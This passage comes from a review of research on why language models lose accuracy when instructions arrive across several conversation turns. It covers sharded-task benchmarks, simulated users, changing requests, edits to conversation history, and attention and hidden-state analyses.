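The loss doesn't appear in every task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did as well translating German documents in pieces as they did translating them all at once. That test used 30 documents, and each new message asked for a translation of everything so far, so the model had to repeat its earlier work but seldom had to change it. Longer documents and pieces of a different size gave similar results.

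From this exception and the six main tasks, Laban and colleagues suggest three conditions under which a model is likely to get lost: the task requires the model to write something new instead of picking out an existing answer, it has enough requirements to make at least three shards, and each new requirement can change the whole solution. This is a hypothesis, since they did not vary the conditions separately.

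A later study gives it some indirect support. Microsoft has published the code for the experiment as *Lost in Conversation*, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) adapted the design to 750 factual questions that require several steps. In one, the user is looking for something created by the actor who voices Glenn Quagmire, a cartoon character. The model has to identify the actor before it can find the answer. Answers are usually a name, a date or something equally short.

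Ten models answering from memory lost 17% of their score when the clues came one at a time, and run-to-run unreliability rose by 47% across the whole study. Both figures are well below those for the original six tasks. The loss may have been smaller because short answers leave little room for remnants of earlier attempts. However, the models, the scoring and the order of the clues also differed, so the comparison is rough.

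In some of Handa and Azad's systems, a search program looked up documents for the model after each message. Part of the loss in those systems came from the rewording alone, because the search program found worse documents when it received a list of clues instead of the original question. Without CONCAT, the researchers would have wrongly attributed that part of the loss to the conversation.

### How realistic the simulated user is

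Laban and colleagues call their experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test", not a measurement of ordinary chats. They note that all the tasks have answers a program can check, so the results may not apply to creative writing. They also note that the experiment used only English text and that a program played the user.

They nonetheless argue that their results probably underestimate how often models get lost with real people. Their simulated user always states the overall aim in the first message, always has a solvable task, and has supplied every necessary fact by the end. Real users give up, misunderstand terms and forget to mention things. *Found in Conversation* (2026), a study of training methods that uses the same kind of simulation, adds that the simulated user never changes its aims, takes back a statement or raises an unrelated subject.

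But in other respects the simulated user makes things harder than a person would. If a model reports a profit of $58,000 after subtracting an agent's fee, most people would ask where the fee came from. The simulated user usually just supplies the next fact. Laban and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that it rarely objected to what the model had done, and its instructions did not encourage it to. It can also answer "I don't know" to a sensible question that a real homeowner might be able to answer.

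CONCAT also doesn't control for errors introduced by rewording. It uses the shards as the researchers approved them, whereas in SHARDED the simulated user rewords each one before sending it. In the manual check, about 96% of these messages conveyed exactly one complete shard, so rewording can't account for much of a 39% loss. The table caption and summary tasks did not involve such rewording.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how much an assistant's score depends on which model simulates the user. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write like a user, using the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 programming and arithmetic tasks. It scored 73.2 when GPT-4o-mini played the user, 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o did, and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did.

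This only partly supports the claim that the original experiment underestimates the problem. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the original task, roughly ten points less than the other two simulators, so the assistant sometimes had less to work with. It also made up extra demands much more often, such as a particular name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands. An assistant that obeyed such a demand could fail a test written for the original task. The lower score therefore has at least three causes: more natural wording, missing facts and new requirements. Only the effect of the wording is purely a measure of how well the assistant follows what the user said.

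Comparisons with real people have led to different conclusions about which way simulated users bias the results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same test. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones.

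Neither study used shards, so neither shows how large the 39% loss would be with real users. They do undermine the assumption that an easy-going simulated user always makes a test easier. Such a user may help a model with simple requests but hinder it with difficult ones, where a real person would notice that something had gone wrong and step in.

Another limit of sharded conversations is that they never require the model to use its own earlier replies. The shards add up to a task originally written as one message, so the user's messages contain everything the model needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls such turns self-contained and contrasts them with referential ones, where the user refers to something the model wrote, as in "sharpen sentence 2", which the model can't do without its earlier draft.

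## Repeat studies with newer models and changing requests

Developers have since replaced all 15 models in that experiment, so its average loss of 39% might no longer hold. Laban's team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a new loss of up to 33%. Results improved most on the Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

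The improvement may be smaller than the change from 39% to 33% suggests. The 39% loss was measured against FULL scores, but The Decoder describes the new baseline as CONCAT, which was about 5% lower than FULL in the first experiment. If the same is true of the newer models, a 33% loss from CONCAT is a loss of about 36% from FULL.

### The same tasks on newer models

Two other groups have repeated the comparison. Liu and colleagues tested three models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. They attribute the lower scores on split instructions to the gap between what users mean and what they write. Each cell below gives the score with the full instruction, then the score with the instruction split into pieces.

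| Model | Code | Database | Actions | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 → 51.4 | 92.5 → 52.5 | 93.7 → 45.5 | 87.2 → 64.9 | 86.9 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 → 39.4 | 96.3 → 49.4 | 90.2 → 35.6 | 94.5 → 69.6 | 91.1 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 98.3 → 78.4 | 94.4 → 43.6 | 92.2 → 42.3 | 94.0 → 78.8 | 94.7 → 60.8 |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for full instructions, but its four task scores average about 91.)

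GPT-5.2 beat the much older GPT-4o-mini on three of the four tasks when the instructions came all at once, but lost to it on three of the four when they came in pieces. It was also less consistent with piecemeal instructions, getting the same result in all five runs on fewer than half of them, compared with about nine in ten of the full instructions.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all six tasks and 627 instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. The two newest models lost the least, though still a good deal. On average, the five models scored about 55 out of 100 when the instructions came in pieces, a drop of 18.6 points, or roughly a quarter of their score.

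### Why the two sets of scores don't line up

DeepSeek V3.2 lost 34 points in one study and 21 in the other, but Liu and colleagues used the version that reasons before it replies. The studies differ in at least five other ways, which affect the size of the gap to varying degrees.

The choice of tasks matters most. Li and colleagues included table captions and summaries, on which the original models scored so low with full instructions that their scores could not fall much further. In the original experiment, the average gap was about 35 points on the four right-or-wrong tasks and about 27 on all six. Leaving out the other two tasks can therefore widen the gap by about eight points even if the models are the same.

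The order of the pieces is also different. Liu and colleagues put them in a logical sequence because, they say, the pieces were shuffled in the original experiment, so the user could ask a model to change something before defining it. That description isn't quite accurate for these four tasks, where the original simulated user chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation. A fixed sequence is tidier, but it prevents the user from answering a model's question if the answer is scheduled for a later message.

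Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs of each instruction. Temperature probably explains little of the difference in average scores, since lowering it didn't close the gap in the original experiment. But a single run of each conversation can't show how much a model's results vary.

Li and colleagues also limited each reply to 1,000 tokens. In the original experiment, answers tended to get longer over a piecemeal conversation, so a limit could cut off more answers in those conversations than after a single full instruction. But it might also stop a model from padding its answer, so the net effect is hard to guess.

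Finally, Li and colleagues scored only the last reply, while the original experiment scored the best attempt. A model that finds the right answer in its fourth reply and spoils it in its fifth would pass in the original experiment but fail in theirs. Scoring the last reply should make the gap larger, so it can't be why Li and colleagues found a smaller one.

For these reasons, the two studies do not show that GPT-5.6 Luna is three times as robust as GPT-5.2. Comparisons between models in the same study are safer.

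### Do all models lose the same share?

In Liu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek lost 36% of its score, GPT-4o-mini 38% and GPT-5.2 47%. These figures fit only loosely with their claim that the relative loss is nearly constant across models.

Li and colleagues' results show more clearly that models don't all lose the same share of their score, at least on this set of tasks. If they did, Grok 4.5 would have lost the most points, because it had the highest score on full instructions. Only GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer.

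The loss also depends on the task. All five models lost heavily on database queries and commands to other software, but little on summaries. On code and arithmetic, some models lost much more than others. Liu and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern, in which DeepSeek lost 20% on code and 54% on commands. If models failed mainly because they all assume the same average user, their losses on the same task would probably vary less.

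The ten models that Handa and Azad tested on factual questions varied even more. When the models answered from memory, Qwen3-4B scored 38% lower on questions given in pieces than on full questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18% lower, while Llama-3.1-8B scored about 5% higher. Llama's gain is unimpressive because it had the lowest score of the ten on full questions, and the conversation format gave it several attempts and counted only the best.

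### When the model can look things up

A model might perform better if it didn't have to rely on memory, so Handa and Azad also tried seven search methods. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer.

Search roughly doubled the scores, but models still did worse when questions came in pieces. The average was 43.6 with full questions. With questions in pieces, it fell to 38.5 when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and to 36.5 when it used only the latest one. Those losses of 11.7% and 16.3% compare with 17% when models answered from memory. In points, though, models lost more with search than without it.

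The table below separates the points lost to rewording the question as clues from those lost to spreading the clues over several messages. For these results, the search used all of the user's messages. A minus sign means the score went up.

| System | Full question | Lost to rewording | Lost to splitting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
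| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

BM25 matches the words of a query against the words of the documents, so conversational filler such as "I'm trying to find out" can make it retrieve the wrong ones. It found 46% of the documents needed for the answer with the original question, but only 19% with the list of clues. Rewording hardly affected HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in the query. Splitting the question across messages then helped BM25, because each message brought another search and another chance to answer.

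So the total loss for BM25 is very weak evidence about whether a model can follow a conversation. Rewording alone caused a larger loss than that total, and the extra searches and attempts hide any harm from splitting. HippoRAG's results are better evidence because most of its loss came after the rewording.

Handa and Azad also compared cases in which the search had found every necessary document in both formats. The piecemeal conversations still scored 11.6 points lower. Handa and Azad conclude that models have trouble combining evidence that arrives over several turns. They may be right, but according to their description, a model's input contains the conversation so far and only the documents found for the current message, so a document from an earlier search could have been missing when the model gave its last answer. This matters most when the search uses only the latest message. In that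 case, the searches in a conversation together found 61% of the necessary documents, but the last one found only 43%.

Stronger models were not reliably more consistent. With search, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both formats but lost 5.4 points on average in the piecemeal conversations, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Even Gemma's results varied nearly twice as much from run to run in the piecemeal conversations as in the other format.

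### Users who change their minds

In all these experiments, the user wants the same thing throughout. According to The Decoder, Laban expected even larger losses when users change their minds. He later tested this with two colleagues.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes what a user wants as a task plus a set of details. A user who asks for a restaurant in New York can then reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task that keeps some of the details (booking a table).

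It is hard to know the right answer at the end of such conversations, so Tack and colleagues worked backwards from existing test questions. By the last message, the user is always asking the original question, so the original answer still applies. To create a revision, a language model replaces one detail with a false value, which the user gives first and corrects later. To create a switch, the model invents an earlier task that shares details with the final one. The researchers discarded a conversation if the facts invented for the earlier task changed the answer to the final one.

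They tested nine models on 200 arithmetic problems, 100 database queries, 100 research questions that require searching a collection of documents, and 50 repairs to real software. In the main experiment, the user made two reveals, two revisions and two switches over up to seven messages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model got the original question in one message and when the request changed during the conversation.

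| Model | Arithmetic | Database | Research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
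| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The three zeros may reflect a limit on tool use rather than a failure to understand every request. Each model could use its tools up to 100 times per user message, and Tack and colleagues report that several models easily reached this limit. Most of those uses went to looking through files, and fewer than 4% to running or changing code. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were allowed 200 uses because they reached the limit more readily, so DeepSeek's unchanged score can't be fairly compared with the zeros.

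Arithmetic gives a cleaner result. Every model scored at least 95% on the original problems, and every model lost between 16 and 22 points.

### What a correction costs

Tack and colleagues then tried each kind of change on its own, two at a time. These are the scores for GPT 5.5.

| What the user does | Arithmetic | Database | Research | Software repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everything at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 | 82.5 |
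| Reveals two details later | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 | 74.5 |
| Revises two details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 | 81.3 |
| Switches task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 | 74.1 |
| Does all of these | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 | 72.1 |

GPT 5.5 scored about one point lower on average when the user revised details, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It scored eight points lower when the user revealed details late, but more than half of that drop came from the research questions. Its fall to 46 on those questions looks partly like bad luck, since it scored 57 on them when the user made all three kinds of change. GPT 5.1 lost at most 1.5 points on arithmetic and database queries from either late details or revisions.

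Switching tasks did much more harm on arithmetic and database queries, lowering GPT 5.1's scores by 11 and 13 points and GPT 5.5's by 11.5 and 15. In one database example, the user has been asking for a list of customers and then says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The model has to drop the list but still count only women who were born before 1950 and live in a certain district.

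GPT 5.1's arithmetic score fell when the request changed more times, but not when the conversation only got longer. The model scored 87.0% after one change of each kind, over four messages. It scored 87.5% when three more messages repeated earlier ones, and 82.0% when those three messages made further changes instead. Letting the model reason before each reply made no real difference.

Tack and colleagues also stopped GPT 5.1 after each message and asked it what the user now wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Much of the drop in arithmetic accuracy may therefore come from working on the wrong question rather than from calculation errors.

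So Laban's expectation was right about users who change the task, but not about users who correct a detail. The finding about corrections is surprising because models failed to replace old values in the earlier experiments. It is also surprising that late details did so little harm to arithmetic, since GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on problems from the same collection when Liu and colleagues gave it the pieces one by one.

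The wording may explain part of this. Tack and colleagues' users announce what they are doing, with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that" or "I forgot to mention". Users in the sharded experiments just state the next fact, without making its purpose clear. But Tack and colleagues' conversations also had fewer late details, and their study did not compare announced corrections with unannounced ones, so the wording is only a likely reason.

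*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found similar results on another task. Models answered questions about videos while the user supplied clues one at a time, and sometimes a new clue ruled out the model's last answer without the user saying so. Fourteen open models repeated the ruled-out answer 29% to 65% of the time. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so 15% to 29% of the time, but they switched to an answer that fitted the clues in only 39% to 62% of cases.

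Models sometimes mishandle even explicit changes to a request. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations containing clarifications, rejections and revisions with matched single messages, and reports performance losses that can persist or grow as the dialogue continues. In a typical error, the model treated something the user had only mentioned, such as a rejected proposal, as if it still applied.

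In a related weakness, programming agents satisfy the new request and neglect the old ones. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents correctly implemented 77.3% of the requirements that brought new information on the first try, but 11.4% of the requirements that had already worked failed at a later check. If five such requirements each had that chance of failing independently, all five would still work only 55% of the time. When told what had failed, agents fully corrected only 15.4% of the failed stages within two further attempts. These results include no single-message version for comparison, so some of the failures may reflect hard programming problems rather than the conversation.

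### The newest models

The most recent models with multi-turn results include GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6, which *UserSWE* (2026) tested as programming agents with a simulated user. By the eighth turn, each had solved between 76.4% and 81.9% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in the first turn. GPT-6-Astra ranked last through the third turn but first by the eighth.

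On a separate set of 42 single-message tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78.6%, Claude Opus 5 64.3%, GPT-6-Astra 61.9% and Grok-4.6 59.5%. Only one task separates Opus 5 from GPT-6-Astra, and one more separates GPT-6-Astra from Grok-4.6. The models' ranking clearly depends on the number of turns, but because the two sets contain different tasks, the difference between a model's scores on them does not show how much conversation lowers performance. Same-task comparisons are available only for slightly older models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

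*ToolTurns* (2026) tests short dialogues more directly, though still imperfectly. It scores an agent on an opening request and two follow-ups that depend on the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on first follow-ups and 68.6% on second ones. All the models lost more at the first follow-up than at the second, much as GPT-4o's reliability had dropped most when a task went from one message to two.

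However, the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones and may have been harder. The model that graded the replies wasn't shown what the agent's tools had returned earlier in the conversation, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused that information. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell only 2.1 points between the opening request and the second follow-up, but it started at 57.6%, the lowest opening score of the models compared.

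## Experiments that edit the conversation history

GPT-5's wrong answers to patients tended to follow one another, but this may be because some threads were harder than others. Any comparison of unedited conversations has this weakness, since whatever caused an earlier error may also have caused a later one. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking a finished conversation, changing one or more of the model's replies, and having the same model answer the same user messages again. The task is then equally hard in both versions, so a consistent difference between them must come from the edit.

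The difference has to be consistent because a model's answer can change even when its input doesn't. The best comparison for an edited conversation is a new run of the unedited one, not the original result. Because the user's messages stay fixed, these experiments measure how a model responds to a transcript, but not how a person would have responded to a better reply. For example, if an experimenter deletes an agent's fee that the model invented in a reply about Josh's house, the user's next message is still the one they wrote after seeing the fee.

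Sinha and colleagues used planted replies to separate the effect of a long history from the effect of the errors that usually come with it. When every earlier running total was correct, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length lowered accuracy somewhat, in addition to the harm done by errors.

Planted mistakes also mislead strong models. *Pigeonholing* reports that wrong answers in the context, either suggested by the user or placed in an earlier reply, cut the scores of models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on programming. If a model always solved a geometry problem correctly, the researchers planted a random whole number from 0 to 100, so the mistake wasn't necessarily one the model would have made. Repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered scores by at least another 14%. In these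 tests, the user repeats the question without commenting on the answer, which few real users would do.

Cheng and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had correctly judged a planted solution to be wrong. In the Game of 24, the model's new solutions still generally resembled the wrong one. Accuracy varied more. The Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than with no planted solution, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. The researchers controlled which solution the model saw but not whether it spotted the error. It may have spotted errors on easier problems, so the recoveries are weaker evidence than the original drop in accuracy.

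### Replacing every earlier reply

Experiments with planted errors show that a bad history can do harm, but they don't show how much harm models' own replies do in practice. To measure that, Li and colleagues reused the piecemeal conversations from their comparison of five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", then had the same model write the last reply again. For Josh's house, the model would see all the user's facts but not the sale price or the fee it had made up.

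Removing the models' own replies from the conversation history raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. The gain of 0.027 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The same models had lost about 0.186 when they received instructions in pieces instead of all at once, so removing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

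The replies may have caused more than a seventh of the damage, because replacing them all removes useful work along with the mistakes, and the two effects partly cancel. On tasks marked right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures, a net gain of 108 successes in 1,924 conversations. Some of these results would have changed on a rerun even without the edit. The placeholder may also do some harm, since a user who asks for a profit figure and gets "Acknowledged" has had no answer.

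The effect depended on the task. Scores rose by 0.223 on commands to other software, where all five models improved, but fell by 0.133 on Python programs, where four of the five got worse. The gain of 0.036 on database queries could be due to chance, and scores on the other tasks changed less. Python scores may have fallen because an earlier draft of a program can already meet most of the requirements, and a model without it has to start again. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

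The effect also differed by model: DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 without its earlier replies, while the other four gained about 0.07 on average. Combinations of model and task that lost the most from splitting also tended to gain the most from the edit (rank correlation 0.55), as expected if the replies caused part of the loss. However, the loss and the gain are both calculated by subtracting the same piecemeal score, so a score that was low by chance would raise both and produce some correlation by itself.

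"Acknowledged" is much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain might have come from a shorter transcript. Li and colleagues tested this on 300 conversations chosen before they saw any results, making a second version of each that repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations with usable results, the short placeholder raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. Length therefore explains little or none of the gain, although the confidence interval for the difference includes values of about 0.04 in either direction. (The gain was larger than 0.027 because this was a different set of conversations, and its margin of error includes 0.027.) Matching the number of words does not exactly match the number of tokens, and a long string of identical words is unusual in a chat.

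Li and colleagues also compared the edit with a plain rerun, using 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. They had the model write its last reply again with the original history and with each placeholder. The short placeholder beat the plain rerun by 0.358 and the long one by 0.367. These gains are much larger than 0.027 because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. They show that the edit does more than give the model another try, but not that it would help this much in ordinary conversations.

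### Replacing one reply at a time

Replacing the whole history can't show which replies caused the harm, so Li and colleagues tested replies individually with a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, and had the model rewrite every reply after it. They repeated this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations, which gave 1,440 usable edits, or about six per conversation.

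At least one edit raised the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), and more than one did in 100 of those. On tasks marked right or wrong, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. On average, 31.5% of the edits to a conversation raised the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it.

These percentages are higher than they would be for conversations in general, because Li and colleagues only used conversations in which the model had done worse with the instruction in pieces than with the full instruction (977 of 2,989). On right-or-wrong tasks, every selected conversation had ended in failure, so no edit could lower the score. Trying about six edits per conversation also makes it more likely that at least one will succeed by chance. If each of six edits had a 15% chance of turning a failure into a success by luck alone, at least one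 would appear to work in 62% of conversations (1 − 0.85⁶).

These experiments therefore need plain reruns for comparison. For 219 edits to the 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues compared each edited run with a fresh run from the same point that kept the original reply. The edited run scored higher 57 times, lower 35 times and the same 127 times. After averaging within each conversation, the gain from editing was 0.085 (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Single replies therefore affect the outcome, but some failures probably went away without any edit, because on a right-or-wrong task an edited run can score lower than a plain rerun only if the plain rerun succeeds.

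The effects of individual edits also varied between runs. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (helpful, harmful or none) all three times, even though the temperature was zero.

In those 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies helped about four times as much as replacing one. A likely reason is that models repeat themselves. If an invented fee appears in three replies, deleting it from one leaves two copies. In the single-edit experiment, the model also rewrote the replies that came after the edit, which could introduce new mistakes.

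The position of a reply barely predicted whether replacing it would help. Replacing earlier replies helped slightly more, with a correlation of −0.14 between position and gain, and the number of messages between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation made practically no difference (−0.005). A rule such as "drop the oldest replies" or "drop the latest one" would therefore miss many harmful replies.

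### Removing replies from real chats

Sharded conversations never require the model's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues also removed those replies from real conversations. They took 350 English chats of five to ten exchanges from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and gave four models either the full history or the reduced one. GPT-5 then compared the two replies for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers judged 80 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 92.5% of them.

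The table shows how many of the four models did about as well or better with each reduced history. A model that did slightly worse still counted if the confidence intervals were no more than ten percentage points apart.

| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
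| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most models did not need the full text of their earlier replies, but they usually needed some record of them. For example, a user who complains that "the second one is not working" is referring to something the assistant wrote. Huang and colleagues classed 33.1% of later messages as follow-ups like this, with no concrete feedback.

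The earlier replies in that comparison came from the stored chats, and other models had written most of them. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did better with placeholders than with the full history. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the full history.

Huang and colleagues also used 103 of Laban and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which are given piece by piece and have definite answers. Accuracy partly recovered when placeholders replaced the model's earlier replies. In one problem, John has an 80-foot tree and can use 80% of it. He cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20, earning $96. When given the height, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It used that figure in every later reply,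 got 16.3 logs and answered $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it answered $96.

In another problem, GPT-5.2 had to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party. Four students drank 1.5 quarts each, 16 others drank 2 quarts each, and 10 quarts were left over, which makes 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. The model gave a correct provisional answer after hearing about the first four students. When the user mentioned the other 16, it started again with only them and answered 10.5 gallons. Here the earlier reply contained no mistake, but the model took the new fact as a replacement rather than an addition. Without the earlier replies, it answered 12 gallons. (Huang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate the problem, so they say nothing about how common it is.)

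To find out how often earlier replies harm later ones in real chats, researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies. It flagged 104 (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. The most common problem was sticking to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. In one case, the user corrected some charting code, and the model adopted the new function names but kept library paths it had invented in its previous reply.

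Huang and colleagues then reran 96 of the flagged cases, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new replies was flagged. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies, not their length, caused the problem. This is probably right, but the test could hardly have come out otherwise, because the checker looked for errors carried over from earlier replies, and those replies had been removed. The result doesn't show that the new replies were better overall. Some of the flagged problems might also have disappeared in a rerun with the original replies left in place, which Huang and colleagues didn't do.

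Both studies found that earlier replies can do harm and that removing all of them is a crude remedy. Their average effects differ because the user in Li and colleagues' conversations never refers to the model's replies, while real users often do. Their arithmetic results also seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues saw a partial recovery, but Li and colleagues saw little change, even though both used problems from the same set. The models were different, and Huang and colleagues told theirs what the placeholder meant, whereas the placeholder "Acknowledged" came with no explanation.

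### When the new history is false

Replacing a model's earlier replies also changes its record of what has happened. In one of the tests with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although it had not written them. A false history matters more when a model takes actions outside the conversation, because deleting the sentence "I've booked it for six o'clock" doesn't cancel the booking.

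Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents filling in plans, such as a week of meals and venues. They stopped the agent at 319 points where it had saved a wrong choice, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In one version, a note identified the mistake and gave the correct choice. In another, the researchers rewrote the agent's action so that it appeared to have saved the correct choice, though the plan still held the wrong one.

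The models saw the same correct choice in both versions, but only the note helped. It raised the share of upcoming entries they got right to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the action lowered the share to 44%, from 50% with the mistake left visible. If models simply copied any answer in the conversation, rewriting the action should have helped too. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that the model may use the history as a list of what remains to be done. However, the versions also differed in other ways, since the note came from the user and appeared at the end.

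A second experiment kept the conversation history the same and varied whether a database change had really been made. When the change had been made, a message saying it had succeeded raised the rate of completed tasks from 38% to 49%, compared with a message saying it had failed. When the change was missing, the same success message lowered the rate from 45% to 28%. So removing an error from the transcript can help in a text-only conversation but do harm once the model has booked, saved or sent something.

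### Fading attention

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes. The weights add up to one, so each message may get a smaller share as the conversation grows.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how chatbots gradually stop following their standing instructions. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with an instruction such as "Always reply in French". The copies followed their instructions less and less. In a smaller model from the same family, the share of attention going to the instruction dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level within each reply. Competition from a growing number of tokens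 can't be the only cause, because it should have made the share shrink steadily.

The researchers say this shows only that the two declines happen together, so they tried changing the attention directly. If the instruction receives a share π of the attention, their method raises it to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales the rest down to fit. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.3. The model then followed its instructions better, and for the same drop in score on a general knowledge test, the method did at least as well as repeating the instruction. Because the researchers changed the attention directly, the result shows that more attention to an instruction can make a model follow it better. It doesn't show that fading attention caused the original decline, because the extra attention might have helped even if the decline had another cause.

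These models are now old, and later work suggests that the decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' behaviour on rewriting tasks and in simulated customer-service conversations drifted at first, then settled at a stable level, and that reminders could shift this level.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents gave more attention to their own earlier replies as the history grew, while attention to the user's side stayed about the same. Tokens in a new reply also gave extra weight to tokens near the same position in earlier replies, which suggests copying.

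Wan and colleagues then trained models to prefer the actions they chose when given only a short history. In Qwen3-8B, this weakened the pattern by about 11% and raised average scores on eight agent tasks by 2 to 5 points, depending on how much history the model was given. The same training changed Llama-3.1-8B's average by less than a point in either direction. Training changes much more than attention, so Qwen's improvement doesn't establish that the pattern had been lowering its scores.

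### Hidden states

Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not what it does with it. A model's hidden state, a long list of numbers computed for each token, is closer to a record of how it has interpreted the text so far. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, took the hidden state hₜ at the end of each user message and followed how it moved through the conversation. If vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the latest move, then

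κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖).

The value is 1 if the state keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. Another measure showed whether the states spread out or bunched together over time. The data came from piecemeal conversations about arithmetic and programming, and from simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop.

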